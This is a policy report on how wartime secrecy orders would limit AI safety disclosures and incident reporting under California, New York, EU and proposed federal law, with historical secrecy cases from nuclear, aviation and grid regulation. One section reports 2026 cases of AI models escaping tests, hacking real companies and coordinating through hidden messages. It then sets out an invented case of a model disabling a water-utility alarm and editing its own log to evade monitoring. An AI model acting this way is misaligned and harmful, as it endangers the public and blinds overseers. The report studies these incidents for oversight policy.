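California's redaction clause covers documents a developer "publishes", so it does not clearly apply to the summaries of internal risks that developers send privately to state officials. For those summaries, a developer under a disclosure ban would have to rely on the law's exceptions for federal law and federal contracts.

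Even under a valid ban, the developer would have to publish everything the ban did not cover. It also could not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If a classified test showed that a model could help make a biological weapon, the developer could omit the result, but it could not write that its testing had found no such danger.

An order might also forbid the company to admit that it had removed anything. California's law allows for this, since it requires the developer to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Readers could not then tell a censored report from a complete one. Officials can avoid most of that harm by letting the developer say that it removed test results under federal law. An enemy would learn little from that statement, and customers would know to ask questions.

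### When Brussels asks for what Washington forbids

A secrecy order on a training method would hardly affect a Californian report, but it could prevent a developer from complying with EU law. The EU's AI Office can ask to see training methods, and an American company that sent them despite the order would commit a crime in the United States. An export control on the method could have the same effect.

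The Act's military exclusion would rarely help. The Act already doesn't apply to a model that only the US military uses, because that model isn't on the European market. If the developer also sells a version to European businesses, the Act covers that version, even if the underlying model is the same. Europe's confidentiality rules don't solve the problem either, because they limit what the AI Office can do with a document it has received, and an American order could forbid the company to send it.

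The code of practice makes some allowance for this conflict. Companies must give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security laws that apply to them require redactions. An American secrecy order would seem to qualify. But the code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, and the Act lets the Commission demand information and fine a company that doesn't provide it. EU treaties let member states withhold information to protect their essential security interests, but don't give that right to the United States or its companies.

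The Commission must consider whether a fine is proportionate, and it would probably hesitate to impose a large one on a company for obeying American criminal law, especially if the company had asked the US government for permission. But it would not have to accept American law as a complete excuse. American courts take a similar view of foreign secrecy laws. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not prevent American courts from ordering a French company to produce evidence.

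The company could ask for a permit or license to give the AI Office a limited version of the information. The US government could also send the information itself under a 2007 agreement in which the EU and the United States protect each other's classified information. If neither worked, the company could keep the model off the European market, or the Commission could restrict or withdraw it. The US government might accept that outcome for one model, but a ban on disclosing any new training method could shut American developers out of Europe while their Chinese competitors stayed.

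European regulators might also lose information. If American companies stopped sending complete reports, the AI Office would know least about the most capable models on its market. It could test the models itself through their ordinary interfaces, but that would show only how they behave, not how the developers trained them.

### Employees who report a danger

Laws that require publication depend partly on employees who notice that a published report is false. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, its term for the most serious failures. A developer cannot punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large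 developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

These protections do not cover reports to journalists. Many engineers outside safety teams are not covered either, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct to the government. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees there would rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to public bodies.

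The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report violations to regulators and, in some circumstances, to the public. But it does not override laws on classified information, and it could not protect an engineer in San Francisco from prosecution in the United States.

An engineer who discovers that her company's published report leaves out a dangerous test result can tell California's attorney general if the company ran the test itself and no federal order covers it. She can do this even if a federal agency has declared its own copy exempt from FOIA. If she learned the result through a classified contract, state law can stop her employer from firing her but cannot protect her from federal prosecution. Lawyers in the attorney general's office would also usually lack the clearance to hear what she knows.

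She would be safer going to a federal inspector general, an independent watchdog inside an agency, whose staff have clearances. Federal law protects many contractors' employees who report serious dangers to an inspector general, but it gives them no new right to disclose classified information to anyone else. Employees working for intelligence agencies have separate procedures for reaching the congressional intelligence committees. An AI company could tell its cleared employees in advance which official can lawfully hear each kind of complaint, because someone with a serious warning who doesn't know might stay silent or commit a crime.

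### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But the bills would give the public very different kinds of evidence, because they differ in who would do the testing.

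The FRONTIER Act has the clearest published rules on redaction. Its July version would have let developers redact their model reports to protect trade secrets, methods of preventing risks, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent organization to assess their safety measures. That organization could see unredacted material at any time. Developers would also have to justify their redactions, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator set standards for those justifications. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

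This is better than California's approach, where a developer mostly judges its own redactions unless the attorney general investigates. But the July bill would have overridden California's and New York's publication laws, and it did not protect whistleblowers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out. An earlier draft had protected workers across the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's revised version, released in November, no longer overrides stronger state laws.

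A federal publication duty would also change how courts resolve conflicts with secrecy law. The Supremacy Clause means federal secrecy law can override a conflicting state law, but it does not rank one federal statute above another. A judge would have to read the secrecy and publication laws together, and a clear redaction rule would make that much easier.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organizations for testing. If a company hires one of them to test a privately funded model, officials cannot normally classify the findings. Licensing creates another risk, because an official who can refuse to approve a model can also pressure its developer to leave something out of the model's report. Congress could reduce that risk by barring the regulator from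 making approval depend on the removal of unclassified safety findings.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

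The SAFE AI Act could also make secrecy easier, because its evaluators would work for the government and officials could classify their reports. The developer could still publish its own tests, but the public might lose access to the evaluators' more independent results. The sponsors' announcement doesn't explain how classified findings would be handled. The sponsors could require evaluators to write an unclassified summary of each assessment.

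### Likely results in wartime

The table shows what happens when a valid federal ban prevents a developer from disclosing some of its training methods and test results. For the FRONTIER Act, it shows the result if Congress passed the July version's redaction rules.

| Duty | Redaction ground | Likely wartime result |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with federal or state law | Stands, without some security details |
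| California: publish basic facts about a new model | Same | Stands |
| California: publish summaries of catastrophic risk results | Same | Shrinks, possibly to a redacted page |
| California: send the state summaries of internal risks | No clear ground, but the law yields to federal law and contracts | Lapses for the banned information |
| California: avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None | Stands |
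| New York: publish a framework and model reports | Apparently close to California's | Probably the same as in California |
| EU: publish a summary of training content | No general national security ground | Mostly stands |
| EU code: publish summaries of the framework and model reports | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Shrinks |
| EU code: give the AI Office full model reports | National security laws that apply to the company | Shrinks |
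| EU: give the AI Office technical documents on request | No exception for American secrecy law | Stands in Europe, so the company risks a fine or leaves the market |
| FRONTIER Act, July version: publish model reports | Trade secrets, risk prevention, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Shrinks in public; verifiers may need clearances to see the rest |

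## Following one incident report through wartime secrecy

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers admitted that models they were testing had broken into real companies' computers. Nearly everything the public knows about these break-ins comes from voluntary statements by the developers and one victim. A wartime government might want to stop such statements, so it matters who else would receive a report of the same facts and what they could do with it.

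### How the 2026 break-ins became public

Hugging Face, a victim, gave the first public account on July 16, when it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to KQED, the company had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, it said it was sharing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened".

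OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research study the agents' records. They could look only at June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Outsiders learned that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 had joined the attack, but they learned much less about when OpenAI knew that something was wrong.

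OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on July 23 and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. They notified the victims on July 27 and the public on July 30. The earliest break-in dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. In one case the model had accessed a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another it had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

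Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In July the company described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had been told they had no internet access but the test setup had left it open. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January, which staff had found while gathering records for an outside review by METR. By then the company had also concluded that its models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It published the record of the run that produced the booby-trapped package so that others could check its analysis.

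Meta disclosed much less. On August 5 it confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. A spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta did not name the victim, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called its statement "very brief and vague". Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for this kind of testing.

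Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular, as Willison (2026) noted. On August 4, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

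The victims of break-ins by Anthropic's models learned of them because OpenAI had published an account of a different break-in. Irregular had also built the tests from which Anthropic's models escaped, so a private warning from Irregular to its customers might also have uncovered the cases at Meta and Google. But nobody at Anthropic knew of its models' break-ins until OpenAI's announcement prompted them to check.

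### Why state law did not require a report

California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as mass casualties
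- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, but they doubt that a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

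California officials agreed that no report was due. On August 10 a Cal OES deputy director told legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the governor's office recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but this is still only a proposal.

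Even a required report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list questions such a report would leave open, including how hard it was to escape the test environment and how long the developer took to notice.

### An invented incident in the third week of a war

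The following case is invented. The United States goes to war on Monday, March 6, 2028. Two weeks later, an American developer is testing the hacking skills of an updated version of a model it already sells in the United States and Europe. The model escapes through an internet connection that a contractor left open, breaks into an Ohio water utility that serves 200,000 people, and switches off the alarm that warns of a chlorine overdose. It then edits its own activity log so that the developer's monitoring software shows an ordinary test.

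An engineer discovers the altered log at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 21. Nobody has come to harm, and the utility has noticed nothing.

This hypothetical incident has to be more dangerous than the 2026 break-ins, because few of the deadlines would otherwise apply. The model deceived its developer and attacked a system that people's lives depend on, so a careful lawyer would probably treat the incident as a critical safety incident. In this example, the developer's shares also trade on a stock exchange, the reporting laws of late 2026 are still in force, and the pending federal rule described below has taken effect.

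| Report | Deadline | Date in the example | Can a public-records request reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to the FBI or another suitable authority | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | March 22 | Often not, because FOIA exempts many law enforcement records |
| Developer to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | March 24 | Probably not, except for harmless parts |
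| Utility to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours after it reasonably believes there was an attack | March 24 | No |
| Developer to the EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | March 26 | Perhaps in part |
| Developer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 business days after it decides the incident is material | March 30, if it decides on March 24 | Public as soon as the company files it |
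| Developer to Cal OES | 15 days | April 5 | No |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The 24-hour warning can go to any suitable authority, and the developer probably still owes Cal OES the longer report. Neither duty requires the developer to warn the victim, but its lawyers would want it to, because people poisoned after a day of silence could sue. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal for submitting reports, and the state's public records law exempts reports submitted to Cal OES. That exemption does not clearly cover a 24-hour warning sent to a county sheriff, for example, who would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions for investigations to withhold it.

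**New York.** According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and its regulator may pass reports on, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

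**The European Union.** The deadlines in the EU's code of practice depend on severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A developer that has signed the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. If the utility restores its alarm within hours, the five-day deadline probably applies. People in the EU can request the Commission's documents, but the Commission must refuse if releasing them would harm public security or defense.

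The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) puts the reporting duty on the organization under attack. It directs CISA to write a rule requiring operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours, and it exempts those reports from FOIA. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. Operators have no duty to report under the Act until a final rule takes effect, so a lawyer should check the rule's status before relying on it. The proposed rule covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, but a system can report only the attacks it notices.

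**Securities law.** A listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This rule already applies to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It applies to OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, which owns xAI, only once that company becomes subject to the SEC's public reporting rules. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so a break-in at another company may not count. Here the altered log was on the developer's system, which gives its lawyers a reason to file, though not a very strong one.

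The Attorney General can delay the filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay would excuse the developer from filing but would not itself prohibit the developer from disclosing the incident. It can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases 60 more. In the example, the longest delay would end on July 28, and the company would need an exemption from the SEC to delay further.

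### Under ordinary law

The war doesn't change any of the deadlines. The developer calls the utility and the FBI on March 21, and the utility's staff turn the alarm back on that afternoon. By April 5, officials in Albany, Brussels and Sacramento also have reports. Cal OES and California's attorney general may share their reports with the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" any risk to national security when they do.

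None of these rules requires anyone to warn other developers, some of whom may use the same contractor and have the same open connection. In 2026, other developers learned from public announcements. The developer in the example is just as free to announce the incident publicly, and it could leave out the alarm's brand until other utilities have protected their alarms.

If the developer stays silent and decides that the incident is not material, the public may hear about it only from the utility or a leak. If neither reveals it, the first public mention could be an anonymous entry in California's yearly summary on January 1, 2029.

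### With a federal exemption

If the developer also sends its report to DHS as PCII or shares the information under the 2015 Act, it could still publish its own copy. The alarm's weakness fits the PCII definition well, and the route into the utility is a cyber threat indicator under the 2015 Act, if Congress has kept that law in force. Neither law clearly covers the developer's analysis of why its model altered the log, so DHS might have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold that analysis.

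More people might get a warning this way than under ordinary law. With the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits, the developer could share the attack method with other companies, and DHS could alert water plants. That alert would help a utility protect its alarm, but it would help another AI developer much less, because that developer needs to know that a model can escape a test and hide what it did.

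The state and European deadlines still apply. The developer's lawyers may be more inclined to advise silence so that Exemption 4 stays available. A journalist who asked DHS in 2040 for the PCII report could still get a refusal.

### Under a classified contract

Now suppose the developer was testing a version built for the Defense Department, and the project's classification guide lists weaknesses and test results as Secret. The developer reports the incident to the agency that hired it, and officials then decide who else may know. A standard defense contract clause already gives contractors 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect defense information on their systems.

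The utility has to act, but nobody there has a clearance. Officials could tell it to restore the alarm and change its passwords without explaining how they know. The agency's head could also use the classification order's emergency clause to tell it more. Either would probably take longer than a call from the engineer who found the log.

Under California's exception for federal contracts, Cal OES might receive little more than a date. The EU's AI Office would not be entitled to a report on a purely military model. SEC rules bar classified information from company filings, so investors would get a vague notice or none. Cleared employees at other developers might receive a briefing, but they couldn't share it with uncleared colleagues who run civilian tests.

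The utility could still talk about what happened on its own computers, because it signed no secrecy agreement. Its managers might tell reporters that someone had switched off a chlorine alarm, and in the third week of a war many people would assume the enemy did it. In 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's explanation. During a war, a similar gap could lead officials without access to the secret to urge retaliation for an attack the enemy never made. At a minimum, the agency would need to tell the people responsible for identifying attackers what had happened. The public might not get the full explanation until officials declassified it, normally within 10 years.

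### Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act

The hypothetical AI Restricted Data law would cover the altered log, the engineer's notes and even the utility's records of the break-in, although nobody at the utility would know that an AI model had caused it.

The engineer would have to work out whether she could legally call the utility. If Congress copied the nuclear law's main crime, the call would probably be lawful, because she would have no reason to expect it to hurt the United States or help another country. But if Congress also copied section 2277 and the developer had a federal contract, she could face a fine for telling someone who wasn't authorized to know. She might reasonably call a lawyer first, and the alarm would stay off in the meantime. Congress could prevent that delay by expressly allowing anyone to warn people in physical danger.

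The developer would need federal permission to send reports to the governments of New York and California or to the European Union, and the officials who read them might need security clearances. Other developers would hear about the failure only if the responsible federal agency told them. If an official explained the break-in to the utility's managers, the managers could commit a crime by publishing the utility's own records, because they would then know what the records contained and might have reason to think the enemy would use them. The public would have to wait until the agency removed the information from the secret category, and the law would not set a date for doing so.

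| Legal situation | Who may read the developer's report | Warning to the utility | Warning to other developers | When the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | The FBI, state regulators, the EU's AI Office and officials with whom they share it | Same day | Only if the developer or an agency chooses | March 21 if the developer publishes; March 30 if it must file with the SEC, or July 28 after the longest delay; otherwise perhaps January 1, 2029, in an anonymous summary |
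| PCII or the 2015 Act | The same officials, plus DHS and those with whom it shares the report | Same day | More likely, at least about the method of attack | The same dates, but the developer has more reason to stay silent |
| Classified contract | Cleared people who need to know | Possibly hours or days later, without an explanation | Cleared staff only | Whenever the utility speaks, but the cause might stay secret for 10 years or more |
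| AI Restricted Data | People whom the responsible agency authorizes | Legal doubts could delay it | Only if the agency authorizes it | No set date |

### What California's yearly summary would preserve

Only one of the six reports in the example, the SEC filing, is meant to be public. Agencies would keep most of the others confidential in peacetime too. A wartime disclosure ban would therefore reduce public knowledge mainly by silencing developers and victims, who supplied nearly all the public information about the 2026 break-ins.

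California's law provides some public information regardless of what a developer chooses to disclose. Every year, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may leave out the best-known break-ins of 2026, because officials decided that OpenAI's did not meet the reporting threshold, and the others appear not to have met it either.

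The summary must also exclude anything that would compromise national security or that federal law prohibits disclosing. A count of incidents would be the easiest part to keep, because an enemy would gain little from learning that developers had reported four incidents, three of them during internal use. But legislators could ask why if the count fell to zero after a new secrecy order.

The causes would be more useful than the count but harder to publish. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a detailed description could identify the developer even without its name. In the example, Cal OES could leave out the utility and its alarm and still report that a contractor had left a test connected to the internet. Other developers would then know what to check, though about nine months late.

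Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, so the Ohio utility could file its own report if it learned that an AI model was responsible. Cal OES must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's. In a war, it could prioritize victims' reports about models whose developers were under a secrecy order.

California could also lose these summaries without any new secrecy law. Cal OES can let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require anything to be sent to California. If federal officials then classified the reports they received, Cal OES would have fewer incidents to review, and its summary could show a false decline in incidents. Cal OES could avoid this by accepting a federal rule only if the state would still receive a count of incidents and their general causes.

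## What secrecy did to accident reporting in other fields

No government has yet applied wartime secrecy to AI incidents, so the best evidence about its effects comes from older fields. In four American cases, officials withheld information about failures from people with good reason to want it. But pilots, nuclear power plants and the Navy's reactor program have kept many reports confidential or secret and still have good safety records.

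### The uranium spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for Navy reactors from highly enriched uranium, which bomb makers could also use. On March 6, 2006, about 35 liters of uranium solution leaked into a glovebox, an enclosure for handling dangerous material, and then onto the floor. Enough solution could have collected in the glovebox or a nearby elevator pit to start a chain reaction, which would probably have killed or seriously injured at least one worker. Workers had reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times, but supervisors assumed it was harmless, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006; Dissemination of Information* (2007).

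The public heard nothing about the spill for more than a year because of a policy that predated it. In May 2004 Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's reactor program, complained in a classified letter that the NRC was publishing too much about Erwin and a similar plant in Virginia. The NRC began marking documents about the plants' Navy work "Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified information. It put the same label on the policy itself and, according to The Vindicator's *Nuclear fuel problems hidden under security*, removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive.

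The NRC dealt with the spill despite the secrecy. It sent an inspection team and reviewed the affected part of the plant three times before letting it restart. Tennessee's radiation office received the inspection report that June, and an NRC inspector spoke to Erwin's mayor.

The residents lost their legal right to request a hearing, however. In February 2007, the NRC ordered the company to improve its safety culture and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. But it marked the order "Official Use Only", so the public could not read the notice and nobody requested one, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007). Congress later asked whether the NRC had considered hearing rights when it adopted the policy. The NRC's chairman, Klein (2007), replied that the agency "did not explicitly address these issues".

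The spill became public because the law requires the NRC to report its most serious incidents to Congress every year. The commissioners took a special vote to let the report name the plant, according to CBS News. After Congress and the press objected to the policy, NRC staff reread the February order and decided they could release all of it, as the NRC's *Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order and Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) explains. People then requested hearings.

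The Navy's concern was reasonable. Klein told Congress that Naval Reactors had given specific examples of published details that could pose security risks. But the NRC had withheld whole files when it could have blacked out the sensitive passages. By May 2008 it was releasing old incident reports with such passages blacked out.

### The bomber crash behind the state secrets privilege

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing six servicemen and three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge in private, so he ruled for the widows.

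The Supreme Court reversed that decision, 6–3, in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), during the Korean War. It held that under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. The justices upheld the government's claim without reading the report, and noted that the widows could still question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded them, according to Inside the Air Force (2003).

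By 2000 the Air Force had declassified the report, and an engineer's daughter bought a copy online. The report contained no details of the secret equipment, but it did contain evidence of negligence that the privilege had kept out of a negligence case. Investigators had found that an engine caught fire and that the Air Force had not installed heat shields required by its own technical orders.

The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the government had committed fraud on the court. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005). Judge Ruggero Aldisert wrote that such claims were so rare that the court had never defined this kind of fraud. The court decided that it requires an officer of the court to deceive the court intentionally. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original 'state secrets' case papers not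 'fraud on court'* (2005), the court found an "obviously reasonable" truthful reading of the Air Force's statements. On that reading, the Air Force had meant that the report could reveal the workings of the B-29 as well as those of the secret equipment.

This ruling decided whether anyone had lied but left open whether secrecy had been necessary. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Louis Fisher told Congress that the executive branch had misled the courts in *Reynolds*. For later cases, the more important problem is that no judge compared the government's claim with the report itself. Reading it privately would have taken a judge little time and might have shown that most of it could be released.

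The Air Force had also argued that confidentiality helps investigators get honest answers. It now conducts a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a second investigation whose report is generally public.

### The 1947 instruction on human experiments

Doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the program in January 1947, it had no documents showing that the patients had consented. A former medical official of the project had just recommended declassifying a report on two of them. An AEC declassification officer objected that releasing the report could lead to a "devastating lawsuit", according to *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). The committee investigated these events for President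 Clinton in the 1990s.

In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission made it a general rule that staff should not release documents about human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and should classify such work as secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes the memo that set out this rule, which became widely known only when the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments released its documents.

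That year the AEC's general manager also adopted better ethical rules, which required that experiments offer patients some hope of benefit and that doctors document patients' consent. The AEC would declassify earlier experiments only if they had met these conditions. None of the 17 plutonium injections carried out before the new rules had met them, so rules meant to protect patients also gave the AEC a reason to keep those injections secret.

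National security had little to do with the Atomic Energy Commission's decision to withhold reports on radioactive injections given to patients. In July 1947, an official at Argonne National Laboratory reported that its biology and health directors saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the reports, but the commission still refused. A fuller 1950 report became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971. Workers benefited from what doctors had learned, while patients and their families didn't know enough to ask for medical help or compensation. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

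Presidential orders since 1951 have limited classification to national security. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found that officials still kept secrets for public relations reasons after that, sometimes by telling researchers to keep unclassified information from the press. A ban on using classification to hide embarrassing information therefore helps only if someone also watches for informal secrecy.

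### Utilities that broke cybersecurity rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, enforces cybersecurity rules for large parts of the US power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When a utility breaks a rule, NERC sends FERC a notice describing the violation, the repair and any penalty. For years NERC published these notices without the utilities' names. Public Citizen, a consumer group, identified Duke Energy as the company that had agreed to pay a record $10 million penalty.

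In August 2019, the staffs of the two bodies proposed publishing each violator's name, the standards it broke and its penalty, while keeping the technical details secret. In September 2020, they recommended withholding the notices entirely because they now thought the security risk outweighed any benefit.

There are good arguments for withholding the names. An attacker could use a list of utilities with weak security to choose targets, especially before the utilities have fixed the problems. Trade associations also warned that utilities might reconsider reporting their own violations if regulators published their names, according to *Regulatory Mutiny* by Secure the Grid, a campaign group that wants the names released.

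The arguments for secrecy are weaker for old violations that utilities have already fixed. Michael Mabee makes this point in *5th Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025), part of his FOIA lawsuit against FERC, which was still pending in January 2025. By January 2022, FERC had given him 141 names and refused 1,349, according to Secure the Grid's *COVERUP UPDATE*. FERC could evidently judge some names safe to release, so it did not need to treat every violation the same way.

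According to *1st Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025), NERC now cites the 2020 staff paper in its notices as the reason for withholding names, though the paper was never a Commission order. Regulators still see the violations and can fine utilities, and FERC staff still publish general lessons from cybersecurity audits. But customers can't tell whether their utility is a repeat offender. The public evidence does not show whether the policy has made the grid safer or more dangerous.

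### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, the pilots of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach an airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. NASA's staff read each report, call the pilot if they need more detail, and remove anything that identifies people or airlines. They then put many reports in a public database and send warnings to whoever can fix the hazard.

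A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates accidents separately and publishes its findings.

The reporting system has received about two million reports, which suggests that pilots trust it. Its effect on accidents is harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Its database also can't show how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report. Still, the system shows that identities can be kept confidential without hiding the hazard. It also does not ban anyone from speaking, so a pilot who files a report can describe the same event in public.

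### Closed reviews at nuclear plants

The nuclear power industry had a similar failure. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues about this error, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, which had the same type of reactor. They made essentially the same mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted.

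The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO inspects and rates each plant about every two years, using a team that includes staff from other plants. The public does not see the ratings, but INPO shares them with the other companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums. INPO also sends lessons from incidents to every plant. The NRC can read the reviews and shut down a plant it considers unsafe.

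Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports and lost in 1992. The appeals court ruled that an agency could withhold information a company had given it voluntarily if the company would not normally release it. The Supreme Court later adopted a broader version of this test in *Argus Leader*.

Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than one per plant a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO criticized poor operations at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting them fixed. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. Top executives left after INPO told the company's board how serious the problems were.

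Closed reviews also miss some problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion.

### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Much of the underlying information is classified, so outsiders cannot check the record for small failures. But a major release of radiation would be difficult to hide, because the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers visit foreign ports whose governments monitor the water.

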